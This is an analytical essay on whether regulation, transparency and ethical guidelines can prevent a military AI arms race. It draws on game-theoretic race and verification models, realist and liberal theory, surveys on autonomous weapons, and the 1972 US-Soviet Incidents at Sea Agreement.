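# Regulation, transparency and ethical guidelines as means of preventing a military AI arms race

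## Arms races and the liberal case for rules and openness

In an arms race, each side builds up its military because the other does. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, plan supplies, steer drones and pick out targets. Many officials and scholars fear an AI arms race, though analysts dispute whether today's competition is one. The usual remedies are regulation (rules on which systems states may build and how they may use them), transparency (exchanging information about systems and intentions) and ethical guidelines that armed forces and companies adopt for themselves.

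These remedies are based on liberal institutionalism, the theory that international institutions help self-interested states cooperate by supplying information, rules and repeated contact. Its main opponents are realists, who hold that states without a common authority over them put relative power first and distrust agreements.

### Military AI, restraint and risk reduction

Military AI means AI that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics to choosing targets. Most of it is not a weapon. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A program that recommends a target to an officer, who then decides whether to fire, is military AI but not an autonomous weapon.

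International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, obliges armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep harm to civilians proportionate to the military advantage they expect. It governs how states fight, but for most weapons it doesn't limit how many they buy, so two states could obey it fully and still be in an arms race.

Arms control agreements limit the numbers, types or uses of weapons. Verification means checking, by inspection or technical means, that a party is keeping such an agreement. Confidence-building measures are less demanding: states exchange information or agree on procedures to prevent misunderstandings and accidents, without limiting any weapons.

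Supporters credit all of these measures with "preventing an arms race", but the phrase covers two different results. Restraint means that a state builds, buys or deploys less than it would have without the measure. Risk reduction means a lower chance of accident or unintended escalation, whether or not anyone arms less. If two navies agree on signals for their uncrewed ships, they may well have fewer collisions while both go on buying ships. They might even buy them faster, since commanders more readily order what they trust. Restraint is also much harder to establish, because it requires knowing what a state would have done without the measure. A state that never fielded a weapon may have lacked the money or a use for it.

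### The security dilemma

Two states can enter an arms race even if neither wants anything the other has. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard explanation. Many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, and no world government exists to protect or reassure them, so they respond in kind. Bars on the windows protect a household without threatening its neighbors, but military protection often does threaten other states. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies, whatever Britain intended.

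Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum that shows how one side reasoned about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain if it alone built one, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be gone, but Britain's position would be no worse than before. The author therefore favoured building, without mentioning the fourth possibility, that neither side build.

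The severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attack, a state can answer its rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival's next step is smaller again, and the build-up levels off. If attack has the advantage, waiting for clear evidence of what the other side is doing is too risky, so states react quickly and on a large scale. When outsiders can recognise defensive weapons, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours.

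Offensive and defensive uses of software seem hard to tell apart. The same image-recognition program can guide an interceptor or a bomber, and an observer can learn little about the code from photographs of the aircraft.

Leaders who do not understand the security dilemma make it worse. They assume everyone can see that their arms are defensive, so when a rival arms in reply, they take it as proof of hostile plans. Jervis cites the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson responded to the idea that anyone might feel threatened by the alliance by citing a biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues.

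### Two games

Game theorists study this problem with simple models in which two states each choose to restrain themselves or to arm. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs to one state, and higher is better.

| Outcome for the state | Prisoner's Dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| It arms, the rival restrains | 5 | 3 |
| Both arm | 1 | 2 |
| It restrains, the rival arms | 0 | 0 |

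In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a state gets a higher payoff by arming, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival arms. If the states play only once, both therefore arm and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained themselves.

Repetition changes the answer, because a state that cheats now can lose the benefits of cooperation later. Suppose each state refrains from arming until it discovers that the other has armed, then arms permanently, and that discovery takes *k* rounds. Let *d* be the discount factor, the present value of one point received in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and is lower if leaders are impatient or expect the relationship to end soon.

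A state that keeps faith gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. A state that cheats gets 5 for *k* rounds and 1 in every round after that, worth [5(1 − *d*^*k*) + *d*^*k*]/(1 − *d*). Keeping faith is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*^*k*) + *d*^*k*, that is, 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*^*k*,

which rearranges to

*d*^*k* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A discount factor of 0.5 is enough to sustain restraint if cheating comes to light after one round, but it must reach about 0.84 if detection takes four rounds. For two states with a discount factor of 0.7, lasting restraint is worth 10 to each. Cheating is worth about 7.3 if the other side notices after one round and about 13.5 if it notices after four. The agreement therefore holds in the first case and fails in the second, although only the speed of detection differs.

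This is the core of the case for inspection. The model somewhat overstates that case because it assumes that violations are always detected eventually and that there are no false alarms. With a rule this unforgiving, one false alarm would end cooperation between two honest states.

In the assurance game, which Jervis calls the Stag Hunt, each state instead prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, including being the only one armed. It may still arm because it doubts that its rival will show restraint. If *p* is the probability it gives to the rival's restraint, then restraint is worth 4*p* and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is at least as good as arming when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, so *p* must be at least 2/3. A government that is only 60 per cent sure of its rival's restraint will therefore arm, even though it would prefer that neither side did.

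Jervis thought that fear of restraining alone, the bottom row, drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and the arithmetic supports this. If a state could survive that outcome more easily, raising its value from 0 to 1, the trust it needed would drop from two-thirds to one-half.

Whether openness can prevent a military AI arms race depends largely on which game the competing powers think they are playing. In an assurance game, a credible exchange of information might be enough, provided that the information is reassuring (in some models of races, openness increases the danger). In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a state that learns its rival is holding back can gain an advantage by arming, and only the prospect of detection and retaliation restrains it. Public statements often sound like the second game. McNamara (2024) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial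 Intelligence* that Vladimir Putin predicts whichever great power leads in AI will eventually dominate the global order. A leader who truly believes this prefers arming while rivals hold back to any other outcome. McNamara adds that such talk feeds the competition it describes.

### What institutions add

Liberal institutionalists agree with realists that states are self-interested. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) argued that realist pessimism about cooperation does not follow even from realist assumptions. States with some common interests often fail to act on them because they lack reliable information about each other and because agreements are hard to negotiate and enforce. Standing institutions reduce these difficulties by defining in advance what counts as a breach, collecting evidence of who is complying, and bringing the same governments together repeatedly, so that a reputation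 for cheating is a disadvantage in later negotiations.

The best-known evidence on repetition comes from *The evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod, 2006; first published in 1984), which describes computer tournaments between strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The most robust strategy cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move. Cooperation of this kind lasts only if the "shadow of the future" is long enough, which in the notation above means a high *d*. It also requires a player to know what the opponent just did. Axelrod's tournaments provided that information automatically, but between armed forces someone has to collect it.

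An institution can help states discover cheating sooner, make them look further ahead, or make each state think the other is more likely to hold back. Jervis had already argued that inspection helps when each side is willing to restrain itself if the other does, though he granted that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee a rival's intentions ten years later. He also recommended breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side risks little at any step and can see how the other behaved at the previous one.

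National measures fit the theory less easily. A weapons review (a state's own legal or policy check before it develops or fields a new weapon) doesn't constrain anyone abroad, and neither do a ministry's ethical principles. These measures can affect a rival's choice only if the rival can see them at work and believes they sometimes stop or delay a weapon. A secret review may greatly improve safety without affecting *p*.

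### Proposals for AI

Writers on AI have used this reasoning to support quite different instruments. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that in spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed a superintelligence equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but that within a year the search for any single institution had faded. It proposes instead a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the rest. Together they would pool scientific knowledge, set common norms and standards, spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries, and protect collective security by deterring and responding to destabilising uses. Since treaties take years to negotiate, the early work would consist of non-binding declarations and norms, some of which might later become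 law.

Carnegie's analysts acknowledge that institutions without central direction leave gaps and duplicate one another's work. They add that a government that dislikes one forum can turn to another or found its own, and that the United States and China are especially likely to do so. The collective-security function matters most for an arms race, and a non-binding start looks weakest there, because in a Prisoner's Dilemma a promise that nobody checks doesn't change the payoffs.

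McNamara draws on the Cold War for a more modest approach, which he calls reciprocal risk reduction. One model is "graduated reciprocation in tension reduction", in which one side makes a small, visible concession and waits for the other to match it before making the next. This is close to Axelrod's winning strategy and to Jervis's series of small bargains. McNamara also hopes that global norms could stigmatise dangerous AI practices, as the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons helped entrench a taboo on nuclear arms.

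In *We Need to Prevent a Global AI Arms Race Now*, a commentary from the Singaporean research school RSIS, Trajano and Ang (2023) call for a broader set of measures: international safety norms, joint research between the major powers, human controls in military systems, and ethical guidelines backed by regulators. They doubt that the major militaries will restrain themselves without outside pressure or the certainty of mutual destruction. They note that nuclear weapons require reactors and enrichment plants, whereas a team can develop AI in an ordinary office. That understates what the largest models require, since training them takes enormous data centres. It seems about right for a targeting program that technicians load onto drones already in service, and there it implies a large *k*.

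Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe start from that difficulty in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays about the race to build AI that matches people across most tasks. They argue that AI falls in an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are so entangled, and often so nearly identical, that inspectors could not check either without learning a state's military and economic secrets. They therefore propose keeping military systems distinguishable from civilian ones instead of trying to limit AI itself. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce the distinguishing markers, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would join to get government contracts and access to markets that would otherwise be closed to them.

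The idea is ingenious, and it directly addresses the problem of telling one kind of system from another. But even a completely successful cartel would only make military AI visible, and states would still have to decide to have less of it.

In the same collection, Karl Mueller treats transparency and technology-sharing agreements as inducements that could dissuade a frightened state from attacking a rival's AI programme. Reducing that risk would be very valuable, but both programmes would continue.

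### The realist objection

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, concluded that institutions have minimal influence on what states do. He reasoned from five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state has some capacity to hurt others, no state can be certain of another's intentions, all states want to survive, and all think strategically about how to survive. He argued that states therefore fear one another, rely on themselves and seek as much relative power as they can get. In his view, states do cooperate, but worries about cheating and about who gains more keep their cooperation limited and fragile.

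Cheating is worse in military affairs than in trade because weapons can shift the balance of power quickly, and the victim may suffer a decisive defeat before it can respond. If the payoff for arming alone in the repeated game rises from 5 to 11, the condition becomes *d*^*k* ≥ (11 − 3)/(11 − 1) = 0.8. With detection after four rounds, the discount factor must now be at least about 0.95. If a single undetected breach could win a war outright, there would be no later rounds in which to retaliate, and the game would reduce to the one-shot version. This is a concern for anyone who expects AI to give one side a sudden, decisive lead.

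The argument about who gains more goes back to Grieco (1988). *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* argued that liberal institutionalists misunderstood how anarchy affects states. A state that fears for its survival compares its gains with its rival's, and may refuse a bargain that benefits both but benefits the rival more.

To model this effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, let each state subtract from its own payoff a fraction *w* of its rival's. The condition for lasting restraint becomes *d*^*k* ≥ (2 + 3*w*)/(4 + *w*). The threshold is the original 0.5 when *w* is 0, about 0.78 when *w* is 0.5, and 1 when *w* is 1. At that point a state cares only about the gap between its payoff and its rival's, and no amount of patience or inspection will sustain the agreement. In the assurance game, once *w* passes 0.25, a state prefers arming alone to mutual restraint, and the game becomes a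 Prisoner's Dilemma.

Mearsheimer knew that the superpowers had signed arms control agreements during the Cold War, but he attributed them to the balance of power. In his reading, rivals can strike deals that roughly reflect the existing distribution of power and satisfy their concerns about cheating. He also observed that liberal institutionalists had built their theory on economic and environmental cases and had largely avoided security. Charles Lipson, himself a liberal institutionalist, had written that the prospects for cooperation were "more impoverished" there.

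Jervis, who did not oppose cooperation, warned in his 1978 article that leaders alert to the security dilemma may mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbour. The British made that mistake with Hitler when they adopted a policy of reassurance that would have suited a Germany content with the status quo.

Liberals have several replies, some stronger than others. John Ruggie answered Mearsheimer that American policymakers after 1945 pursued institutional aims in the United Nations, NATO and European unification, often against realist opposition at home. This shows that statesmen valued institutions, but not that any state armed less because of them.

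Duncan Snidal challenged the relative-gains argument against cooperation and found that it holds mainly between two states. The effect weakens considerably with more than two competitors, and it matters much less when the underlying game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. This is a strong general defence of cooperation, but it is less reassuring for military AI, where the United States and China are the front-runners and each watches the other most closely.

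Realists and neoliberals are closer on cheating than their polemics suggest. If Cold War agreements had to satisfy concerns about cheating, verification is the obvious candidate for what satisfied them. In *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, Jervis (1999) argued that both schools see plenty of conflict in the world, and that their real disagreement is about how much of it is unnecessary, given that states seek security.

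This disagreement can be tested. If Mearsheimer is right, governments will accept measures on military AI that constrain them little, and strong states will keep the systems they plan to build out of any agreement. If the liberals are right, some state should at some point give up a system it wanted and could have had, because an institution convinced it that its rival would also hold back. Only evidence of such restraint can settle the matter, since a realist state would also reduce the risk of starting a war by accident.

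The instruments on offer differ widely in how much they ask.

| Instrument | What it asks of a state | Does it bind? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-building measures | Share information or follow agreed procedures | Some do; many are voluntary | Mostly the parties themselves |
| National weapons reviews | Examine a weapon before developing or fielding it | Only the state's own officials | Internal reviewers |
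| Ethical principles | Keep to standards that the armed force or company has set itself | Not under international law | Mostly the body that adopted them |
| Voluntary declarations | Endorse norms for responsible military use of AI | No | No inspectors |
| A treaty on autonomous weapons | Give up some weapons and accept limits on others | Only states that join | Depends on the text they agree |
| Nuclear pledges | Keep the decision to launch in human hands | Politically, not legally | No inspectors |
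| Verified limits | Cap or give up weapons and let others confirm it | Yes | Yes, by inspection or technical means |

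## When openness slows a race and when it speeds one up

A state that opens itself to a rival shows whether it is keeping its promises, which is the main concern of the liberal case for inspection. But inspections and data exchanges usually also reveal something about how capable its forces and laboratories are, and in some formal models of technology races that knowledge makes the race more dangerous.

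### Racing a rival of known or unknown strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

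In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where no team cares who wins, to 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. They solved for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice, under three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows all of them.

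Suppose *µ* = 2, *e* = 1, and two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, the equilibrium safety level is half that capability. The stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.8, wins, and runs a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows its rival could score 1.2 by dropping every precaution. To stay ahead, it can choose a safety level of at most 0.4, which raises the risk to 60 per cent.

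Now lower the weaker team's capability to 0.4. With private information nothing changes, and the risk is still 20 per cent. With public information the leader knows that nobody can catch it, takes every precaution, and the risk falls to zero. So publicity is dangerous when the teams are close and helpful when they are far apart. Averaging over all possible pairs of capabilities, the formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

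| *µ* | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A low *µ* means that cutting corners matters a lot compared with skill. Extra competitors also usually raise the risk. With five teams instead of two, the public-information risk in the top row rises from 42 to 67 per cent.

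Public information can be safer than private information when *µ* and enmity are both low, as the bottom row shows and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of their paper. They therefore overstate the result in their abstract, where they write that the danger increases the more teams know about capabilities. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives, but no defence ministry can choose not to know about its own programme, so the comparison that matters for policy is between private and public information.

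The model also gives teams no option to stay out of the race. They choose only how careful to be, so a lower risk in the table means fewer accidents and doesn't imply that teams build fewer weapons.

### Luck and small leads

In that model the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the answer by adding luck. They kept most of the set-up, with two states instead of several teams, but made the leader's chance of winning

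1/[1 + exp(−*m* × lead)],

where the lead is the difference in scores and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of victory when *m* is 1, about 77 per cent when it is 6, and 98 per cent when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns back into Armstrong's.

Risk generally rises with decisiveness, since a state has little reason to skimp on safety if doing so barely improves its odds. The effect of openness also depends on decisiveness. In a simulation with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information was safer than private information when decisiveness (*m*) was below about 6 and more dangerous above it. When luck matters more, risk falls most in a close race between rivals who know each other's strength, because each gains much less by cutting safety further. When capabilities are secret, a weak state still has reason to gamble, so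 it reduces its risk-taking more slowly as the role of luck grows.

Both basic models also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed the loser's work to be dangerous as well, both sides took fewer precautions, because each side's precautions slowed only itself but protected both. That version looks closer to military AI, where two armies can field unreliable systems at the same time.

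The historical examples are suggestive but uneven. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower had given low priority to the speed of the American satellite programme. He reversed course after the launch showed publicly that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and the first American satellite followed about four months after Sputnik. This fits the prediction that public information speeds up a race between close rivals. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race, but it is a poor example of a close contest because its capability was far below that of the superpowers.

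The missile race of the same years is Emery-Xu and colleagues' main case for openness. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. Bad information may have started the US programme, but by their own figures the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after Washington had learned it was ahead.

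The paper acknowledges that states in its model cannot choose what to disclose, spy on each other, make agreements or stay out of the race. Some related work relaxes these limits. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, and unlike a promise to be careful, it involves real restraint by the laggard.

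### When regulating a race helps

An authority could require precautions instead of publishing information. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when such a requirement would leave the competitors better off. In its model, careful developers advance at speed 1 and careless ones at a higher speed *v*, but a developer that always skips precautions loses everything with probability *r*. The first to finish takes a large prize, and developers who finish together split it. Over time, developers copy strategies that do well.

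Two careful developers get half the prize each. Two careless ones also get half each, *v* times as fast, but keep it only with probability 1 − *r*. If the prize is near and much larger than anything earned along the way, care is therefore better for the group when *v*(1 − *r*) is less than 1, which means *r* > 1 − 1/*v*.

The calculation differs for an individual developer, because a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. If a developer is equally likely to meet either type, it earns *v*(1 − *r*) × (1 + ½) by being careless and only ½ by being careful. Care then spreads through the population only when *r* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

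If careless work is 1.5 times as fast as careful work, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, developers are careful even without regulation. Between the thresholds, everyone would gain if all were careful, but competition makes them all careless, so regulation helps. Below 0.33, regulation makes developers worse off because it delays benefits that, for them, outweigh the risk.

That last finding depends on whose welfare is counted. Han and colleagues count only the competitors' payoffs. They show that the results hold when one developer's disaster also hurts the others, but they leave out harm to outsiders. A one-in-four chance of disaster would fall within the range where they advise against regulation. If an autonomous weapon fails, it may harm civilians who belong to neither side, and a regulator who gave those civilians any weight would step in at a lower level of risk.

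The length of the race also matters. When the prize is far off and developers benefit mainly from what they earn at each step, careless strategies die out if either the risk of disaster or the chance of being found out is high enough. If both are low, Han and colleagues again find that regulators should encourage risk-taking. A military competition with no obvious finish line probably resembles this long race more than the short one, so inspection looks more promising, at least as a way of making states careful. But a government convinced that a decisive breakthrough is two years away will behave as if it is in the short race.

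### Proving compliance without exposing oneself

Two states that arm against each other often end up roughly where they could have by negotiating, but with less money. The usual explanation for why they arm anyway is that they fear cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find this explanation incomplete, because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they like. But inspections can also expose a state to attack, since inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack it.

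In their model, state A monitors state B, which could arm. (They obtain similar results when both can arm.) For a deal to work, A's chance of detecting cheating must be high enough that B is better off complying, and whatever A learns must not make attacking or out-arming B more attractive than keeping the deal.

Some illustrative numbers show how these requirements can collide. Let a lasting peace be worth 10 points for the two states to divide. If they fight or race now, each gets 4 and the other 2 are wasted. If B manages to arm first, it can secure 9. A round of secret arming costs B 0.2 and succeeds with probability 0.3, the discount factor is 0.9, and *t* is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. B will comply if

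0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7*t*) × 2 ≥ 0.9 × 0.3 × (9 − 4) − 0.2.

The left side is the most that A can offer B for complying, the 2 points saved by avoiding conflict, multiplied by the chance that B loses that offer by arming. The right side is B's expected gain from arming, minus the cost. The condition holds when *t* is at least about 0.48. The two can make a deal without inspections if A's satellites and spies would catch at least that share of attempts to arm. If they would catch only 30 per cent, B has to let inspectors in.

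But the inspectors might also learn where B's air defences are weak, which would make conflict worth more than 4 points to A. Above about 4.7 points, no deal is possible, even if inspectors would catch every violation. The 10 points are then too few to give A what it could get by exploiting its knowledge and B what it could get by expelling the inspectors and arming.

Coe and Vaynman show that without this side effect, a deal is always available, however strong the temptation to cheat. This seriously challenges Mearsheimer's argument that fear of cheating keeps cooperation fragile. But their result assumes that both governments want a bargain, and Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* reasonably objects that verification becomes the main obstacle only once they do.

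Their strongest evidence comes from the years between the world wars, because the same governments managed to limit one kind of weapon but not others. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of any new one. The treaties held back construction of large warships for over a decade, though spending on other arms continued.

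Proposals to limit aircraft and armies failed. Factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and conscripts could return to uniform, so only intrusive inspections would have been convincing. The Allies had inspected Germany in this way after 1919 and thought it worked. But Britain would not accept such inspections itself, because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard" to allies as well as enemies. The British worried that if France discovered how little they had in stock, it would stop trusting their guarantee against Germany.

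In Iraq the same problem contributed to a war. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its work on weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the Special Security Office, which both hid weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was encouraging coups, and recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials worrying that further inspections would endanger the regime. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off between transparency and security, the war would have been avoided. That is less certain, because the United States was already trying to overthrow Saddam, and even full inspections might not have satisfied it.

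A proposed Cold War freeze on strategic weapons failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded after satellites had improved. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible when negotiators replaced "anytime, anywhere" inspections with narrower ones that both sides considered safe.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst for weapons that are small, quick to produce, spread over many sites and similar to civilian products. They contrast warships with cyber weapons on these grounds. Most military AI is more like cyber weapons, although new inspection techniques might ease the trade-off by revealing less.

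### How people react to a rival's weapons

Survey researchers have tested a smaller part of the argument: whether people who dislike autonomous weapons still oppose them when others are building them.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter found in a 2013 survey that a majority of Americans, including a majority of military personnel, opposed autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz then ran an experiment to see how firm this opposition was. Using a convenience sample, he compared people who read an unframed question with people who read versions that mentioned protecting US troops or stated that the weapons were, or were not, more effective than alternatives (*Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, 2016). The unframed group was mostly opposed, as in Carpenter's survey, but support rose significantly when the weapons seemed more necessary. In a lecture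 covered by The Colgate Maroon-News (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*), Horowitz said that moral qualms "go away" when people hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology.

Carpenter objected, in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), that such prompts prime respondents. Horowitz replied that the purpose was to measure the effect of context. Both have a point. The experiment shows that opinion can move, but it does not show how far it might move in the other direction, because Horowitz included no version in which the weapons were clearly worse than the alternatives.

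Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39 per cent of Americans in a recent Gallup poll supported US development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. When asked to suppose that other countries developed the weapons first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against. Answers to a hypothetical question are weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups.

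A 2025 preprint, *AI on the Battlefield?*, reports an experiment with 2,500 US respondents. News that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons raised support for developing them but did not change support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People who want limits but won't give up the weapons unilaterally are behaving like players in an assurance game, which is encouraging for liberals. The effect of news about allies is harder to explain by fear, though. Perhaps some respondents become more comfortable with a weapon once other countries have it.

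Evidence from outside the United States is less direct. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, in January 2026 about six uses of military AI, lethal and non-lethal, with varying degrees of human control. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military AI overall, as were people in Europe who distrusted Russia. *Beyond Killer Robots* suggests that some respondents regard dangerous technology as a strategic necessity. If so, publicising the risks may not produce restraint, but these are correlations, and other explanations are possible.

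Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets affected opinion similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was highest in China.

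### From respondents to governments

Unlike survey respondents, defence ministries have classified intelligence, budgets to defend and contracts that run for decades. Horowitz notes that most citizens know little about foreign policy and take their cues from political elites, so an official who wants a weapon may help create what later looks like public demand for it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) points out that the Gallup result echoes how US defence officials already describe competition with China. The poll cannot show whether officials are shaping public opinion or responding to it.

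Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, got closer to the people who advise governments by surveying officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. But the experiment tested what makes officers trust AI in strategic decisions, not whether they would forgo it if a rival did. War games have the advantage that players must respond to one another, though they don't stand to lose a real budget or war.

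The models have the opposite weakness. They are explicit about strategy but treat each government as a single calculating player, and nobody can measure the models' key quantities. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is difficult to quantify, and suggest inferring what governments believe about it from how confidently those governments predict rapid progress. By that test, many governments now think they are in a decisive race, and the speed of recent AI progress makes this easier to believe. In the short run, they will behave much the same whether or not the belief is correct.

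### Where the liberal prediction holds

Openness should lead states to arm less if they are arming mainly out of doubt about each other or because they overestimate each other. It also helps if a small lead gives little advantage, or if the gap is so wide that the weaker side sees no point in racing. The effect depends too on what states disclose. A government may be reassured to learn that a rival has stopped building but alarmed to learn that it is catching up. The survey results suggest that the public reacts to news of a build-up in much the same way.

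None of this produces an agreement unless each side can check the other's compliance without either side revealing too much. Either satellites and spies must be enough on their own, or inspections must reveal little beyond compliance. The interwar powers could meet this condition for battleships but not for aircraft.

Inspectors might be able to verify a limit on the number of large uncrewed warships today without learning military secrets. Verifying a ban on software that lets those ships fire without an operator would probably reveal too much, because an inspector who examined the code closely enough to confirm compliance could also learn how the ships find their targets and how to hide from them.

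## The Incidents at Sea Agreement and confidence-building measures for military AI

In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their crewed ships and aircraft would behave, and many proposals for confidence-building measures on military AI borrow from it. Rival navies can make such agreements without inspecting the inside of each other's vessels, because anyone nearby can see how a ship manoeuvres.

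### How the 1972 agreement worked

During the 1960s Soviet warships began operating far from home, often close to American ones, and the two navies harassed each other. Pilots buzzed ships, captains "shouldered" rival vessels by bumping into them, and both sides staged mock attacks. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes a Soviet bomber that made several close passes by the American carrier *Essex* in May 1968, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew.

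The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in late 1970. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, think fear of escalation was probably the main reason it accepted. A Soviet exercise in 1970 involved more than 200 ships and showed how easily large fleets could end up close together, where one collision might draw in every ship nearby. A Soviet interpreter said privately that naval leaders doubted whether some of their young captains had the maturity or ship-handling skill for such encounters. By then, Soviet spy ships off the American coasts were also as easy to harass as American ones, and relations between the two governments were improving.

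US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It required captains to follow the international rules for preventing collisions and to keep well clear of the other side's ships, especially when those ships were launching aircraft or taking on supplies. Ships could still spy on each other, but only from a safe distance. Both sides gave up mock attacks, aerobatics over ships and shining lights into a rival's bridge. They agreed to use common signals, including one to show that submarines were exercising below, and to warn sailors and pilots in advance of dangerous activities on the high seas. A 1973 protocol also banned mock attacks on merchant ships.

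The negotiators set no minimum distances. According to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Moscow wanted them but the US Navy insisted on general rules of good seamanship, and Russian officials were still raising the subject in 2016.

The navies dealt with violations themselves. An aggrieved navy complained to the other side's naval attaché instead of going through diplomats, and officers met every year to review incidents. The arrangement had a hard test in April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. The United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days against the *Harlan County*, a landing ship that was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual meeting, due in Moscow in May. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*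 (Winkler, 2022) recounts that a legal adviser talked officials out of it by arguing that the United States could seek redress at the meeting and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach of the whole accord. The US delegation went but declined the more extravagant entertainment.

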